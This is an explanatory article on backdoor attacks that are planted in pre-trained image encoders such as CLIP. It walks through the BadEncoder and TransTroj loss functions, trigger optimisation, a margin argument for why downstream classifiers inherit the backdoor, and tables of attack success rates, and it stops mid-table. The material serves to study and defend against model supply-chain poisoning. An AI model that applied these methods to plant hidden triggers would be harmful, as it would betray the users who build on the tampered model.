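# Backdoors in the embeddings of pre-trained models, and why downstream validation misses them

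## Pre-trained models, embeddings and backdoors

A pre-trained model is a machine-learning model that a company or research group trains on a broad collection of data and releases for others to adapt. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output of the attacker's choosing when an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. If a pre-trained model has a backdoor, a product built on it can inherit the backdoor and still perform well in tests on ordinary data.

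People download models because training them is expensive. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, and one of its larger versions took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors. OpenAI published model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so a firm with a few thousand images can start from those weights.

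### Encoders and embeddings

An encoder is the part of a model that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the input for the rest of the system. In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues used embeddings of 512 numbers. Training adjusts the encoder so that similar inputs get similar embeddings. One common method, contrastive learning, needs no labels. It takes two altered copies of the same picture, such as two different crops, and trains the encoder to give the copies similar embeddings and different pictures dissimilar ones. CLIP applies this idea to pictures and their captions, with one encoder for images and another for text. Given a batch of N pictures and their N captions, training makes the embeddings in the N matching pairs more similar and those in the N² − N mismatched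 pairs less similar.

"Similar" here usually means a high cosine similarity. Treat each embedding as an arrow; cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the arrows' lengths. The value is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions.

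Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per picture, and gave one photograph of a dog the embedding (3, 4), another dog (4, 3) and a truck (4, −3). Each embedding has length 5. The two dogs have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, while the first dog and the truck have (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. Now suppose someone tampers with the encoder so that the same truck, with a small sticker on it, gets the embedding (6, 8). Its similarity to the first dog is 50 / (10 × 5) = 1, a perfect match even though its embedding is twice as long, because cosine similarity ignores length.

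### Three ways to build on an encoder

A user applies a pre-trained model to a downstream task, which is a specific job such as sorting photographs of road signs. The training method that needs the least compute is a linear probe, in which the user freezes the encoder, runs the labelled pictures through it and trains a small classifier on the resulting embeddings. Some researchers use a slightly larger classifier. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), for example, used a network with two hidden layers and also kept the encoder frozen.

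In full fine-tuning, the user attaches a classifier to the encoder and trains both together, so every weight in the model may change. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared this method with linear probing. On test data that resembled the training data, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%. On test data that differed from the training data, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%. Users therefore have good reasons to choose either method. The choice affects security because linear probing leaves an attacker's changes to the encoder intact, while fine-tuning may overwrite some of them.

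Zero-shot classification involves no training, but it requires a model with both an image encoder and a text encoder, such as CLIP. The user writes a sentence for each class ("A photo of a dog"), and the text encoder turns the sentences into embeddings. The model assigns a new picture to the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's embedding. CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training pictures. Radford and colleagues point out that the sentence embeddings act as the weights of a linear classifier. The arithmetic is close to that of a linear probe, and the user again leaves the published image encoder unchanged.

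### What counts as a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) defines a backdoor attack by two conditions. The model must reach the user's required accuracy on held-out data, and its prediction must differ from that of an honestly trained model on every input that has a property known only to the attacker. This property is the presence of the trigger, and an input to which the attacker has added the trigger is a triggered input. In a targeted attack, the kind that matters most for encoders, the attacker also chooses the wrong answer, called the target class, in advance.

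Their experiments show how little a backdoor may cost in ordinary performance. On handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They then turned to American road signs. When a stop sign carried a small yellow square, the backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time; on clean signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honest network. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network reported a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

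All later work measures clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that a model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the downstream model assigns to the target class. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives these as Pr[f(x) = y] and Pr[f(T(x)) = target], where f is the model, y the correct label and T the operation that adds the trigger. An attacker wants a classifier on the backdoored encoder to have the same clean accuracy as one on the clean encoder, and an attack success rate approaching 100%.

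An attack success rate means little without a baseline, because some triggered inputs would land in the target class anyway. Jia and colleagues measured this baseline by showing the same triggered images to classifiers built on a clean encoder. On STL10, a set of everyday pictures in ten classes, 10.38% of triggered images were classified as the target class with the clean encoder, and 99.73% with the backdoored one. On a set of house-number digits, the clean encoder's rate was as high as 46.11% because the target class was the most common digit. A 46% success rate on that task would therefore not be evidence of a backdoor.

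The same baseline helps to distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial example, which is an input with a small, deliberately computed change that makes a clean model fail. An adversarial example exploits a weakness that the model already has, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the weakness and can choose a convenient trigger, such as a plain square, that would have little effect on a clean model. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because researchers have found single perturbations that make a clean model misclassify many different pictures, and the attack in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts by optimising a trigger against the clean model before altering any weights.

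Planted errors are harder to catch in testing than ordinary ones. Radford and colleagues give the example of "boxer", which means a dog in a list of pet breeds but which a text encoder may place near athletes. A test set with enough examples of boxers will expose that unplanned mistake. A planted error depends on a pattern that the user has no reason to include in the test set.

### From backdoored classifiers to backdoored encoders

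BadNets also included an early test of whether a backdoor carries over to a retrained model. Gu and colleagues took the backdoored classifier of American signs, kept its feature-extracting layers fixed and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs, as a user might. The new classifier scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a classifier retrained from a clean model, and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The trigger lowered the accuracy of the classifier without a backdoor by 2.5 points, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 11 of the 13 points lost. When Gu and colleagues amplified the neurons that responded only to the trigger, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The backdoor survived in a weak form, lowering accuracy without steering predictions to a class of the attacker's choice.

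Researchers then developed backdoors that downstream models would inherit more reliably. In 2019 Yao and colleagues planted a targeted backdoor in a "teacher" classifier so that classifiers adapted from it would carry it too, though according to Jia and colleagues the method needed a large labelled dataset for the victim's task. By 2021 researchers had turned to encoders that learn without labels. BadEncoder altered such an encoder's weights directly so that triggered inputs received embeddings like those of the target class. Jia and colleagues describe BadEncoder as the first backdoor attack on these encoders, while *The Platonic Defense* (2026) credits Carlini and Terzis, who poisoned the training data. The attacks have since spread beyond classification. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists BadVision, which uses a backdoored encoder to make vision-language models describe things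 that are not in the picture.

### Who controls what

The attacker in this literature is either the organisation that trains the encoder or a third party who downloads a clean one, alters it and publishes the result. Both have full access to a clean encoder. Jia and colleagues assume the attacker also has unlabelled images and at least one reference image, an ordinary picture of the target class that shows where the class lies in embedding space. Neither kind of image is hard to get. Jia and colleagues used one reference image by default, and Wang and colleagues downloaded ten per class from the internet.

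After the model is published, the user picks the downstream task, collects the data, trains the classifier and runs the tests. The attacker can't see or influence any of this, and Tao and colleagues specify that the attacker doesn't know the classifier's design either. Similar limits apply in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), where the attacker tampers with the model's executable structure instead of its weights. The user doesn't know the trigger, the target class or whether the model has a backdoor.

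The attack depends on two assumptions. The attacker must eventually get a triggered input to the finished system, by sending it a picture or by putting a sticker where its camera will point. The attacker doesn't need the user's data, but must also guess a class that the user's task will include. A backdoor aimed at sunflowers won't work on a classifier of road signs, because it has no sunflower class. Wang and colleagues' description of their attacker as having no prior knowledge of the downstream task is therefore a little too strong.

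### Three meanings of "indistinguishable"

Papers on these attacks often call triggered inputs "indistinguishable" from clean ones, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Some papers claim that the triggered image looks normal to people. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) measures this with SSIM and PSNR, which compare images in pixel space, and with LPIPS, which is closer to how people judge similarity. Many attacks use triggers that are easy to see. For example, BadEncoder's default trigger is a white square of 10 by 10 pixels in a 32 by 32 image, which covers nearly a tenth of it.

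Wang and colleagues instead mean that the embedding of a triggered input is close to the embeddings of genuine target-class inputs. A more exact name for this is target-class indistinguishability. Formally, the similarity between the triggered and genuine embeddings must exceed a chosen threshold. The triggered picture may look nothing like the target class to a person. A plot in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) shows this kind of closeness for an attack whose target class was the Rottweiler. Pictures with the trigger were close to the Rottweilers in the backdoored encoder but spread almost evenly among all the classes in a clean one.

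Tao and colleagues tested BadEncoder for distribution-level indistinguishability, which means that triggered inputs, as a group, are spread through embedding space in the same way as clean inputs. BadEncoder failed by a wide margin. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two clouds of points lie, was 0.1073 between triggered and clean inputs, compared with 0.0075 between two random batches of clean inputs. Triggered inputs also cluster tightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between pairs, whatever the images showed, compared with 0.27 for clean inputs. *DSBA* (2026) describes the same separation in BadEncoder's embeddings.

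An input can match the target class and still be an outlier. The embedding of the truck with the sticker, (6, 8), points in exactly the same direction as the dog's, which is enough for a zero-shot classifier to label it a dog. But it is twice as long as any clean embedding. Tao and colleagues saw a similar difference in a real backdoored encoder, where triggered embeddings had a few values above 1.0 and clean embeddings had almost none.

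The attack works only because the embeddings of triggered inputs are close to the target class. A normal-looking image helps the attack get past a human inspector, and a normal spread of embeddings helps it get past statistical detectors, but neither is necessary for the misclassification. Tao and colleagues showed this with their own attack, which cut the distance between triggered and clean inputs to about a tenth of that in earlier attacks and kept a comparable success rate. A detector that looks for outlying embeddings therefore relies on a feature of earlier attacks that an attacker can remove.

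## How a trigger is tied to a target class in embedding space

In Jia and colleagues' BadEncoder, the attacker trains a clean encoder further to meet two goals. The effectiveness goal is for images with the trigger to get nearly the same embedding as a reference image of the target class. The utility goal is for images without the trigger to keep the embeddings they had before.

### The objective

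Write f for the clean encoder, f′ for the altered copy, r for the reference image and x for a picture from the attacker's unlabelled collection. With one trigger and one reference image, the objective has three terms, the first and last averaged over the collection:

L₀ = −cos(f′(x with trigger), f′(r))

L₁ = −cos(f′(r), f(r))

L₂ = −cos(f′(x), f(x))

Training adjusts f′ to minimize L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms. Because of the minus signs in the loss terms, a smaller total means more similar embeddings.

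L₀ moves the embedding of every triggered picture towards that of the reference image, while L₂ keeps the embeddings of clean pictures near their original positions. L₁ does the same for the reference image. Without it, the encoder could satisfy L₀ perfectly by mapping both the triggered pictures and the reference to an empty part of the embedding space, where a later classifier might assign them to any class. L₀ and L₁ therefore serve the effectiveness goal together.

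The formula contains no labels and no downstream classifier, so the attacker can finish the work before the user has collected any data.

Jia and colleagues tested what each of the three terms contributes by leaving it out. They used an encoder trained on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and built classifiers for the everyday pictures of STL10, with "truck" as the target class. A classifier built on the clean encoder had an accuracy of 76.14%. With all three terms, the attack kept clean accuracy at 76.18% and had a success rate of 99.73%. Without L₀ the success rate was 9.48%, about the same as with a clean encoder, and without L₁ it was 59.15%. Removing L₂, the term meant to keep the attack hidden, lowered clean accuracy to 50.08% and the success rate to 9.09%. The success rate fell because the damaged classifier no longer recognised the reference image as a truck, so it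 didn't classify triggered pictures that matched the reference as trucks either.

L₂ covers only the attacker's own pictures, which will differ from the user's. To test how much this matters, Jia and colleagues used only food photographs as the attacker's unlabelled collection. The attack's success rate was still 98.15% on everyday pictures and 93.27% on road signs, though it fell to 84.80% on house numbers. Classifiers' accuracy on clean pictures was at most 0.2 percentage points lower than with the clean encoder.

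Even so, clean embeddings stay only approximately where they were. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) examined Noisy Alignment, a different encoder backdoor that works through poisoned training data, using the lorikeet, a kind of parrot, as the target class. The embeddings of clean pictures of other birds moved towards the target, while those of unrelated classes remained stable. BadEncoder penalises such drift directly, so the effect may be smaller there, but side effects are most likely in the classes nearest the target.

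### Why a classifier trained on clean data inherits the backdoor

Suppose a user freezes the altered encoder and trains a classifier on correctly labelled pictures. The encoder places those pictures about where the clean encoder would have, so trucks are still near other trucks, and the classifier learns to label that region "truck". The reference image is in the same region. When someone submits a picture of a cat with the trigger, the encoder places it there too, and the classifier labels it "truck". The classifier has learned the task properly, but its training data contained no triggered pictures, so it could not learn that they are different.

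If a triggered picture and the reference had identical embeddings, any classifier whose only input is the embedding would give them the same label, however the user had designed or trained it. Real attacks achieve only an approximate match, so we need to know how close is close enough for the classifier to give the same label. For a linear classifier, such as a linear probe, the answer can be derived in a few lines of algebra and is a special case of a result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018).

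A linear classifier has a list of weights w for each class. It scores an embedding z for class k as w_k · z + b_k, where b_k is a constant, and chooses the class with the highest score. Let u be the embedding of the reference image and t the class that the classifier gives it. The reference's margin over a rival class k is the difference between the two scores:

margin_k = (w_t − w_k) · u + (b_t − b_k)

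Now replace u with z, the embedding of a triggered picture. The margin changes by (w_t − w_k) · (z − u). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the margin can shrink by at most

‖w_t − w_k‖ × ‖z − u‖

If this product is smaller than the reference's margin over every rival class, the triggered picture gets the same label as the reference.

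The attacker reduces the distance ‖z − u‖ through L₀. The user's training determines the class weights and the margins, which the attacker never sees. This hinders the attacker little, because for any class weights that give the reference a positive margin, the attack succeeds if the distance is small enough.

### A worked example in two dimensions

For example, a classifier might have two classes, truck and cat, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no bias terms. The reference image, a truck with the embedding (1, 0), scores 1 for truck and 0 for cat, so its margin is 1. A picture of a cat with the trigger gets the embedding (0.98, 0.20).

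- The two embeddings differ by (−0.02, 0.20), which has length √0.0404 ≈ 0.201.
- The class weights differ by (1, −1), which has length √2 ≈ 1.414.
- The largest possible loss of margin is 0.201 × 1.414 ≈ 0.28.

Since 0.28 is well below 1, the classifier must label the triggered cat a truck. Scoring it directly gives 0.98 for truck and 0.20 for cat, a margin of 0.78. The actual loss is 0.22, slightly less than the maximum of 0.28, because the maximum assumes the embedding moved in the most damaging direction.

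The attack can fail if the classifier only just recognises the reference, even when the attacker matches the embeddings as well as before. With a reference at (0.55, 0.45), the margin is 0.10. The same shift puts the triggered picture at (0.53, 0.65), and the classifier correctly calls it a cat.

This argument uses distance, but BadEncoder's objective uses cosine similarity. The two are interchangeable when all embeddings have length 1, because the squared distance then equals 2 − 2cos. A cosine similarity of 0.98, for example, means a distance of 0.2. When lengths vary, a triggered embedding can point in the right direction and still be far away, like the truck with the sticker at (6, 8), which is 5 units from the dog at (3, 4). The inequality doesn't guarantee the same label at that distance, but a linear classifier without constant terms would still give both the same label, since doubling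 an embedding doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged. The condition is therefore sufficient for the backdoor to carry over, but not necessary.

Jia and colleagues' classifiers had two hidden layers and so weren't linear, but Tsuzuku and colleagues also prove a version for non-linear networks. The label stays the same if the margin exceeds √2 × L × distance, where L is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the network's output can change per unit of change in its input. Tsuzuku and colleagues wanted to guarantee that a small change to a picture could not fool a classifier. With a backdoored encoder, the same stability helps the attacker, because embeddings near the reference's get the reference's label. The guarantee is loose in practice. For one network with ordinary training, the value of L that Tsuzuku and colleagues could compute was about 40 times their estimate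 of the true value. The algebra explains why a downstream classifier inherits the backdoor, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

### What the attacker has to get right

The downstream classifier gives a triggered picture the same label as the reference image, even if that label is wrong. Jia and colleagues ran the attack with three photographs of trucks from the internet. The first gave a success rate of 99.73%, the second 11.64% and the third 0.23%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The downstream classifiers had misclassified the second and third photographs. The 0.23% rate is far below the 10.38% that a clean encoder gives, which suggests that the trigger still worked but moved pictures to a class other than truck. When the attacker used all three photographs together, the success rate was 99.24%. Collecting several reference images is therefore an easy precaution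 for an attacker who can't test the final classifier.

The attacker must also have guessed a class that the downstream task includes. In its BadEncoder experiments, *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) had to add the target class, with pictures of it, to downstream datasets that lacked it before measuring an attack success rate. Without that step, the margin argument still predicts that triggered pictures will tend to share the label that the classifier gives the reference image, but the attacker would be unable to choose that label.

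How hard this condition is to meet depends on what the attacker knows about likely users. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker anticipates the family of tasks and the meaning of the target class. For example, the attacker might expect hospitals to build pneumonia detectors and collect a few public X-rays. They don't claim that their attack transfers to unrelated tasks. The condition changes when the encoder is part of a vision-language model, because the model answers in free text and has no fixed list of classes. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) studies this setting.

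An attacker can also guess several target classes and plant a backdoor for each in one encoder, using a separate trigger and reference image for each class. Jia and colleagues did this for airplanes, horses and trucks, with success rates above 99.7% for all three. They then used one encoder to attack three downstream tasks, with success rates of 93.35% on road signs and 100% on both everyday pictures and house numbers. A backdoored encoder on a public website could therefore threaten users who train classifiers for different tasks.

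### Results on publicly released encoders

Jia and colleagues first attacked encoders that they had trained themselves. Across six combinations of training data and downstream task, success rates ranged from 95.04% to 99.73%. They also adapted the 2019 attack by Yao and colleagues to these encoders and supplied the labelled pictures it needs, but its success rate never exceeded 24.16%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Yao and colleagues designed their attack for ordinary classifiers.

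The tests more relevant to users of public models used two released encoders, one that Google trained on ImageNet and the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP. The baseline in the table again comes from classifiers built on the clean encoder.

| Encoder and classifier | Downstream task | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | Baseline | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
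| Google, trained classifier | Road signs | 76.53% | 78.42% | 5.47% | 98.93% |
| Google, trained classifier | Everyday pictures | 95.66% | 95.68% | 10.24% | 99.99% |
| Google, trained classifier | House numbers | 72.55% | 73.77% | 32.28% | 99.93% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | Road signs | 82.36% | 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | Everyday pictures | 97.09% | 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |
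| CLIP, trained classifier | House numbers | 70.60% | 70.27% | 20.79% | 99.99% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Road signs | 29.83% | 29.84% | 1.96% | 99.82% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Everyday pictures | 94.60% | 92.80% | 10.08% | 99.96% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | House numbers | 11.73% | 11.16% | 53.55% | 100.00% |

The largest loss of clean accuracy, 1.8 points, came in zero-shot classification of everyday pictures. This fits the attack's design, which changes only CLIP's image encoder and leaves the sentence embeddings that serve as class weights unchanged. Unlike a trained classifier, a zero-shot classifier has no training step in which to adjust to a small drift in the image embeddings. The last row is weak evidence, because 11.73% accuracy on house numbers is hardly better than guessing among ten digits, and more than half of the triggered pictures were assigned to the target class even with a clean encoder.

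The users in all these experiments kept the encoder frozen. BadEncoder is much less effective under full fine-tuning. It also packs triggered inputs into a dense cluster that a scanner can look for.

In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) reproduced the attack on a public version of CLIP and also found that whether the backdoor is inherited depends on how the user applies the model. They paired image and text encoders from clean and backdoored models and measured how often each pair assigned images containing the trigger to the target class. The rate was 99.98% with the backdoored image encoder and a clean text encoder, but 9.88% with a clean image encoder and the backdoored model's text encoder, the same as with two clean encoders. The backdoor is therefore entirely in the image encoder, and classifiers that use its embeddings inherit it.

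The same backdoored model had almost no effect in image–text retrieval, where the measured exposure was 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Xiang and colleagues attribute the difference to which part of CLIP a system relies on. BadEncoder acts through the image embeddings, and its influence weakens when the search starts from a text query. They tested five existing attacks, but mainly on one CLIP architecture and one set of images, so the pattern may not hold for every search system. Still, a high success rate in classification is weak evidence of how a backdoor will affect other uses of the same encoder.

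### Object detection and segmentation

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it, and an instance segmentation model also marks which pixels belong to the object. Both usually start from a pre-trained encoder. In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023; published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues investigated whether such systems inherit a backdoor. They counted the attack as successful if the system reported an object of the target class, usually a banana, at the position of the trigger.

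Ordinary backdoors mostly failed to carry over from classification to object detection. Liu and colleagues planted seven earlier kinds of backdoor in image classifiers, where success rates ranged from about 82% to nearly 100%. They then froze the encoders and trained object detectors on top. On ImageNet pictures, all but one of the success rates fell below 2%, and the exception was 9.37%. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the highest was 6.90%. BadEncoder, planted in an encoder trained without labels, succeeded 73.71% of the time in classification but only 0.40% in detection.

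This happens because a classifier uses a representation of the whole picture, while a detector uses features of separate regions. An attacker targeting a classifier can therefore train the encoder to respond to the combination of trigger and background. In a detector, the link between the trigger alone and the target class may be too weak to produce a bounding box. The margin argument doesn't apply to detectors, because it concerns an embedding of the whole picture.

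Liu and colleagues gave the trigger the texture of the target class, such as the surface of a banana, because encoders detect textures for many tasks. They also trained the encoder on triggers against a plain background, so that it would associate the trigger itself with the class. With a frozen encoder, the new attack had a success rate of 88.20% in object detection on ImageNet pictures. On COCO, its success rate ranged from 86.64% to 99.00% in object detection and from 88.90% to 99.60% in segmentation, depending on the target class. When they trained with the same textured trigger on ordinary photographs, the success rate in object detection was only 20.35%, so the plain background matters a great deal.

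These high figures come from encoders trained on labelled images. On the encoder trained without labels, where BadEncoder reached 0.40%, the new attack reached 37.60%. This is the fairer comparison with BadEncoder, and it shows that such an encoder can pass a backdoor to a detector, though much less reliably than to a classifier.

A clean model might also respond to a trigger that looks like banana skin. Liu and colleagues report a baseline for one larger model, ViTAEv2-B, whose clean version already classified all triggered pictures as bananas, so this model's classification result is not evidence of a backdoor. In detection, however, the attack's success rate was 0.70% with the clean encoder and 52.90% with the backdoored one, a difference that must come from the altered weights. The standard measure of detection accuracy also fell from 54.6 to 50.1. In three-dimensional detection for driving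 scenes, the attack's success rate was only 11.86% and 10.40% on two systems, compared with zero for their clean versions, and the attack again reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

Liu and colleagues also let the user train the later layers of the encoder along with the detector. After this partial fine-tuning, the 88.20% success rate on ImageNet detection fell below 20%.

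## Resemblance before and after tampering: the TransTroj attack

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *TransTroj*, designed an attack to survive full fine-tuning. (The version published at the Web Conference in 2025 is titled *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*.) They argue that earlier backdoors fade because a white square or similar patch never appears in the user's data, so the user's training doesn't maintain the link between the patch and the target class. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting. The TransTroj attacker therefore first finds a trigger that makes pictures resemble the target class in the clean encoder, then alters the weights.

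### Two kinds of resemblance

The attacker wants the user's finished classifier to label clean pictures correctly and triggered ones as the target class, but cannot train the encoder directly for this without the user's data and classifier. Wang and colleagues instead train the encoder for similarity between embeddings, which the attacker can measure with only the encoder, unlabelled pictures and a few reference images.

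As before, f is the clean encoder and f′ the altered copy. Write T(x) for a picture x with the trigger added, and g for a genuine picture of the target class. The triggered picture and the genuine one are pre-indistinguishable if

cos(f(T(x)), f(g)) > ε₁

and post-indistinguishable if

cos(f′(T(x)), f′(g)) > ε₂

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are similarity thresholds whose values the definitions don't specify. Both conditions are forms of target-class indistinguishability, the first for the untouched encoder and the second for the altered one.

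Suppose the clean encoder gives a sunflower the embedding (1, 0) and a cat (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding the trigger changes the cat's embedding to (0.6, 0.8), which raises its similarity to the sunflower to 0.6. After the attacker alters the encoder's weights, the triggered cat's embedding becomes (0.98, 0.20), and the similarity rises to about 0.98. If ε₁ is 0.5 and ε₂ is 0.9, the triggered cat meets both conditions. A linear classifier with weights (1, 0) for sunflower and (0, 1) for cat would classify the triggered cat correctly before the weights are altered, with scores of 0.8 for cat and 0.6 for sunflower. Afterward it would classify it as a sunflower, with scores of 0.98 for sunflower and 0.20 for cat.

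### Why an early resemblance might make a backdoor last

When a user fine-tunes the model on pictures that include sunflowers, the training keeps or strengthens the features the encoder uses to recognise a sunflower. If the trigger, unlike a white square, works by activating some of the same features, every real sunflower in the user's data also helps to maintain the backdoor.

A simple identity makes the argument more exact. Call the difference between the embeddings of a triggered picture and a genuine one the gap. After fine-tuning,

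new gap = old gap + (movement of the triggered embedding − movement of the genuine embedding)

The distance between the two embeddings changes only if they move differently. In the example, the triggered cat at (0.98, 0.20) is 0.20 from the sunflower at (1, 0). If fine-tuning adds (0.3, 0.4) to both embeddings, the distance stays at 0.20. If it adds this only to the sunflower, the distance grows to 0.38. Wang and colleagues in effect predict that the two will move together because they depend on the same features.

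The TransTroj paper also makes a stronger claim, that pre-indistinguishability "remains unaltered by the fine-tuning process" because it doesn't depend on the backdoor. This is true only of the clean encoder, which the victim never uses. The victim downloads the tampered encoder f′ and fine-tunes it into a third encoder, where the resemblance may not persist. Two pictures can have similar embeddings because of different features in the earlier layers, and fine-tuning that changes one set of features but not the other will separate the embeddings. The early resemblance is a reason to expect the backdoor to survive fine-tuning, but it doesn't guarantee that it will.

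Optimising the trigger first may also mean that the weights need to change less, which is the reason *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* gives for doing so in its attack, BadVision. A smaller change should do less damage to clean accuracy, but it won't necessarily last longer.

### The two training stages, with the signs corrected

In the first stage, the attacker leaves the encoder alone and adjusts the trigger, a faint pattern that covers the whole picture. A fixed limit on the change to each pixel keeps it faint. Let c be the average of the clean encoder's embeddings of the reference images. The attacker minimises

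L_pre = −cos(f(T(x)), c)

averaged over the unlabelled pictures. In the second stage, the attacker keeps the trigger fixed and trains the encoder to minimise L_post + λL_func, where λ is a weight and the two losses, averaged over the same pictures, are

L_post = −cos(f′(T(x)), c)

L_func = −cos(f′(x), f(x))

The published formulas for L_post and L_func lack their minus signs. If they use a similarity measure, as the paper's definitions require, minimising them as printed would push triggered pictures away from the target class and clean pictures away from their original embeddings. The backdoor wouldn't work, and the encoder would be useless for ordinary tasks. But Wang and colleagues report high success rates and good clean accuracy, and elsewhere in the paper they correctly describe the second stage as maximising similarity to the target, so the mistake is almost certainly in the printed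 formulas and not in the experiments.

The TransTroj paper's description of λ is also odd. λ multiplies the term that protects clean embeddings, so a larger value should preserve accuracy, but the paper reports that accuracy falls when λ becomes large. In practice, λ may have multiplied the other term.

TransTroj has no counterpart to BadEncoder's L₁, which stops the reference image from drifting. It doesn't need one, because c is a fixed list of numbers from the clean encoder. However, this means that L_post compares triggered pictures with the target class's old position, whereas post-indistinguishability concerns its position in the altered encoder. The triangle inequality connects the two:

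‖f′(T(x)) − f′(g)‖ ≤ ‖f′(T(x)) − c‖ + ‖c − f(g)‖ + ‖f(g) − f′(g)‖

L_post reduces the first term on the right, at least in direction. The second term is small if the genuine picture resembles the reference images. The third is small if the altered encoder gives genuine target-class pictures the same embeddings as before. L_func encourages this, but it is applied only to the attacker's own collection.

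### Success after full fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues tested four publicly available models. Three were trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. These were the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and VGG-11 and the transformer ViT-B/16. The fourth was CLIP, whose image encoder they altered. The six downstream tasks were to classify everyday pictures into 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), German road signs (GTSRB), objects in 101 and 256 categories (Caltech 101 and Caltech 256), and cat and dog breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet).

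The attacker had 50,000 unlabelled ImageNet pictures and ten reference images for each target class. The user added a linear classifier and trained the whole model for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran BadEncoder and NeuBA, which ties its triggers to made-up embeddings instead of reference images. This comparison covers three of the four models, with the following attack success rates after fine-tuning:

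| Attack | Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Road signs | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 9.81% | 1.12% | 5.75% | 1.04% | 26.87% | 81.28% |
| BadEncoder | VGG-11 | 9.64% | 3.81% | 5.71% | 58.99% | 33.59% | 75.14% |
| BadEncoder | ViT-B/16 | 0.09% | 0.41% | 0.25% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| NeuBA | ResNet-18 | 13.74% | 4.62% | 7.71% | 9.85% | 2.92% | 4.47% |
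| NeuBA | VGG-11 | 57.17% | 49.35% | 53.29% | 63.88% | 48.69% | 60.53% |
| NeuBA | ViT-B/16 | 81.95% | 78.19% | 67.91% | 64.92% | 56.30% | 64.98% |
| TransTroj | ResNet-18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.68% | 98.79% | 99.73% |
| TransTroj | VGG-11 | 99.51% | 100% | 94.03% | 93.95% | 91.47% | 99.07% |
| TransTroj | ViT-B/16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.36% | 99.80% | 100% |

TransTroj's success rate was above 99% on all six tasks with ViT-B/16. Its lowest rate was 91.47%, with VGG-11 on Caltech 256. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because some classes lie close together in embedding space. BadEncoder's success rate was below 10% in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task.

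Clean accuracy with TransTroj was within one percentage point of the clean model's in 15 of the 18 combinations. The two large losses were both on pets, at 3.57 points with VGG-11 and 3.49 points with ViT-B/16.

Wang and colleagues also measured the success rate after every epoch. TransTroj's largest decline was on Caltech 101, from 99.71% after the first epoch to 98.68% after the twentieth. NeuBA's rate on Caltech 256, by contrast, dropped from 97.33% after two epochs to 46.32% after twelve. TransTroj's results are the best direct evidence that it is durable, because they show no gradual decline that would defeat the attack after a few more epochs. However, they come from one fine-tuning procedure per model, and a user who trains more aggressively could get a different result.

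### Does the trigger need to be optimised?

To test the first stage, Wang and colleagues replaced the optimised trigger with three others and left the rest of the attack unchanged. They used ResNet-18, with "sunflower" as the target class. The success rates after fine-tuning were:

| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 68.84% | 10.94% | 6.29% |
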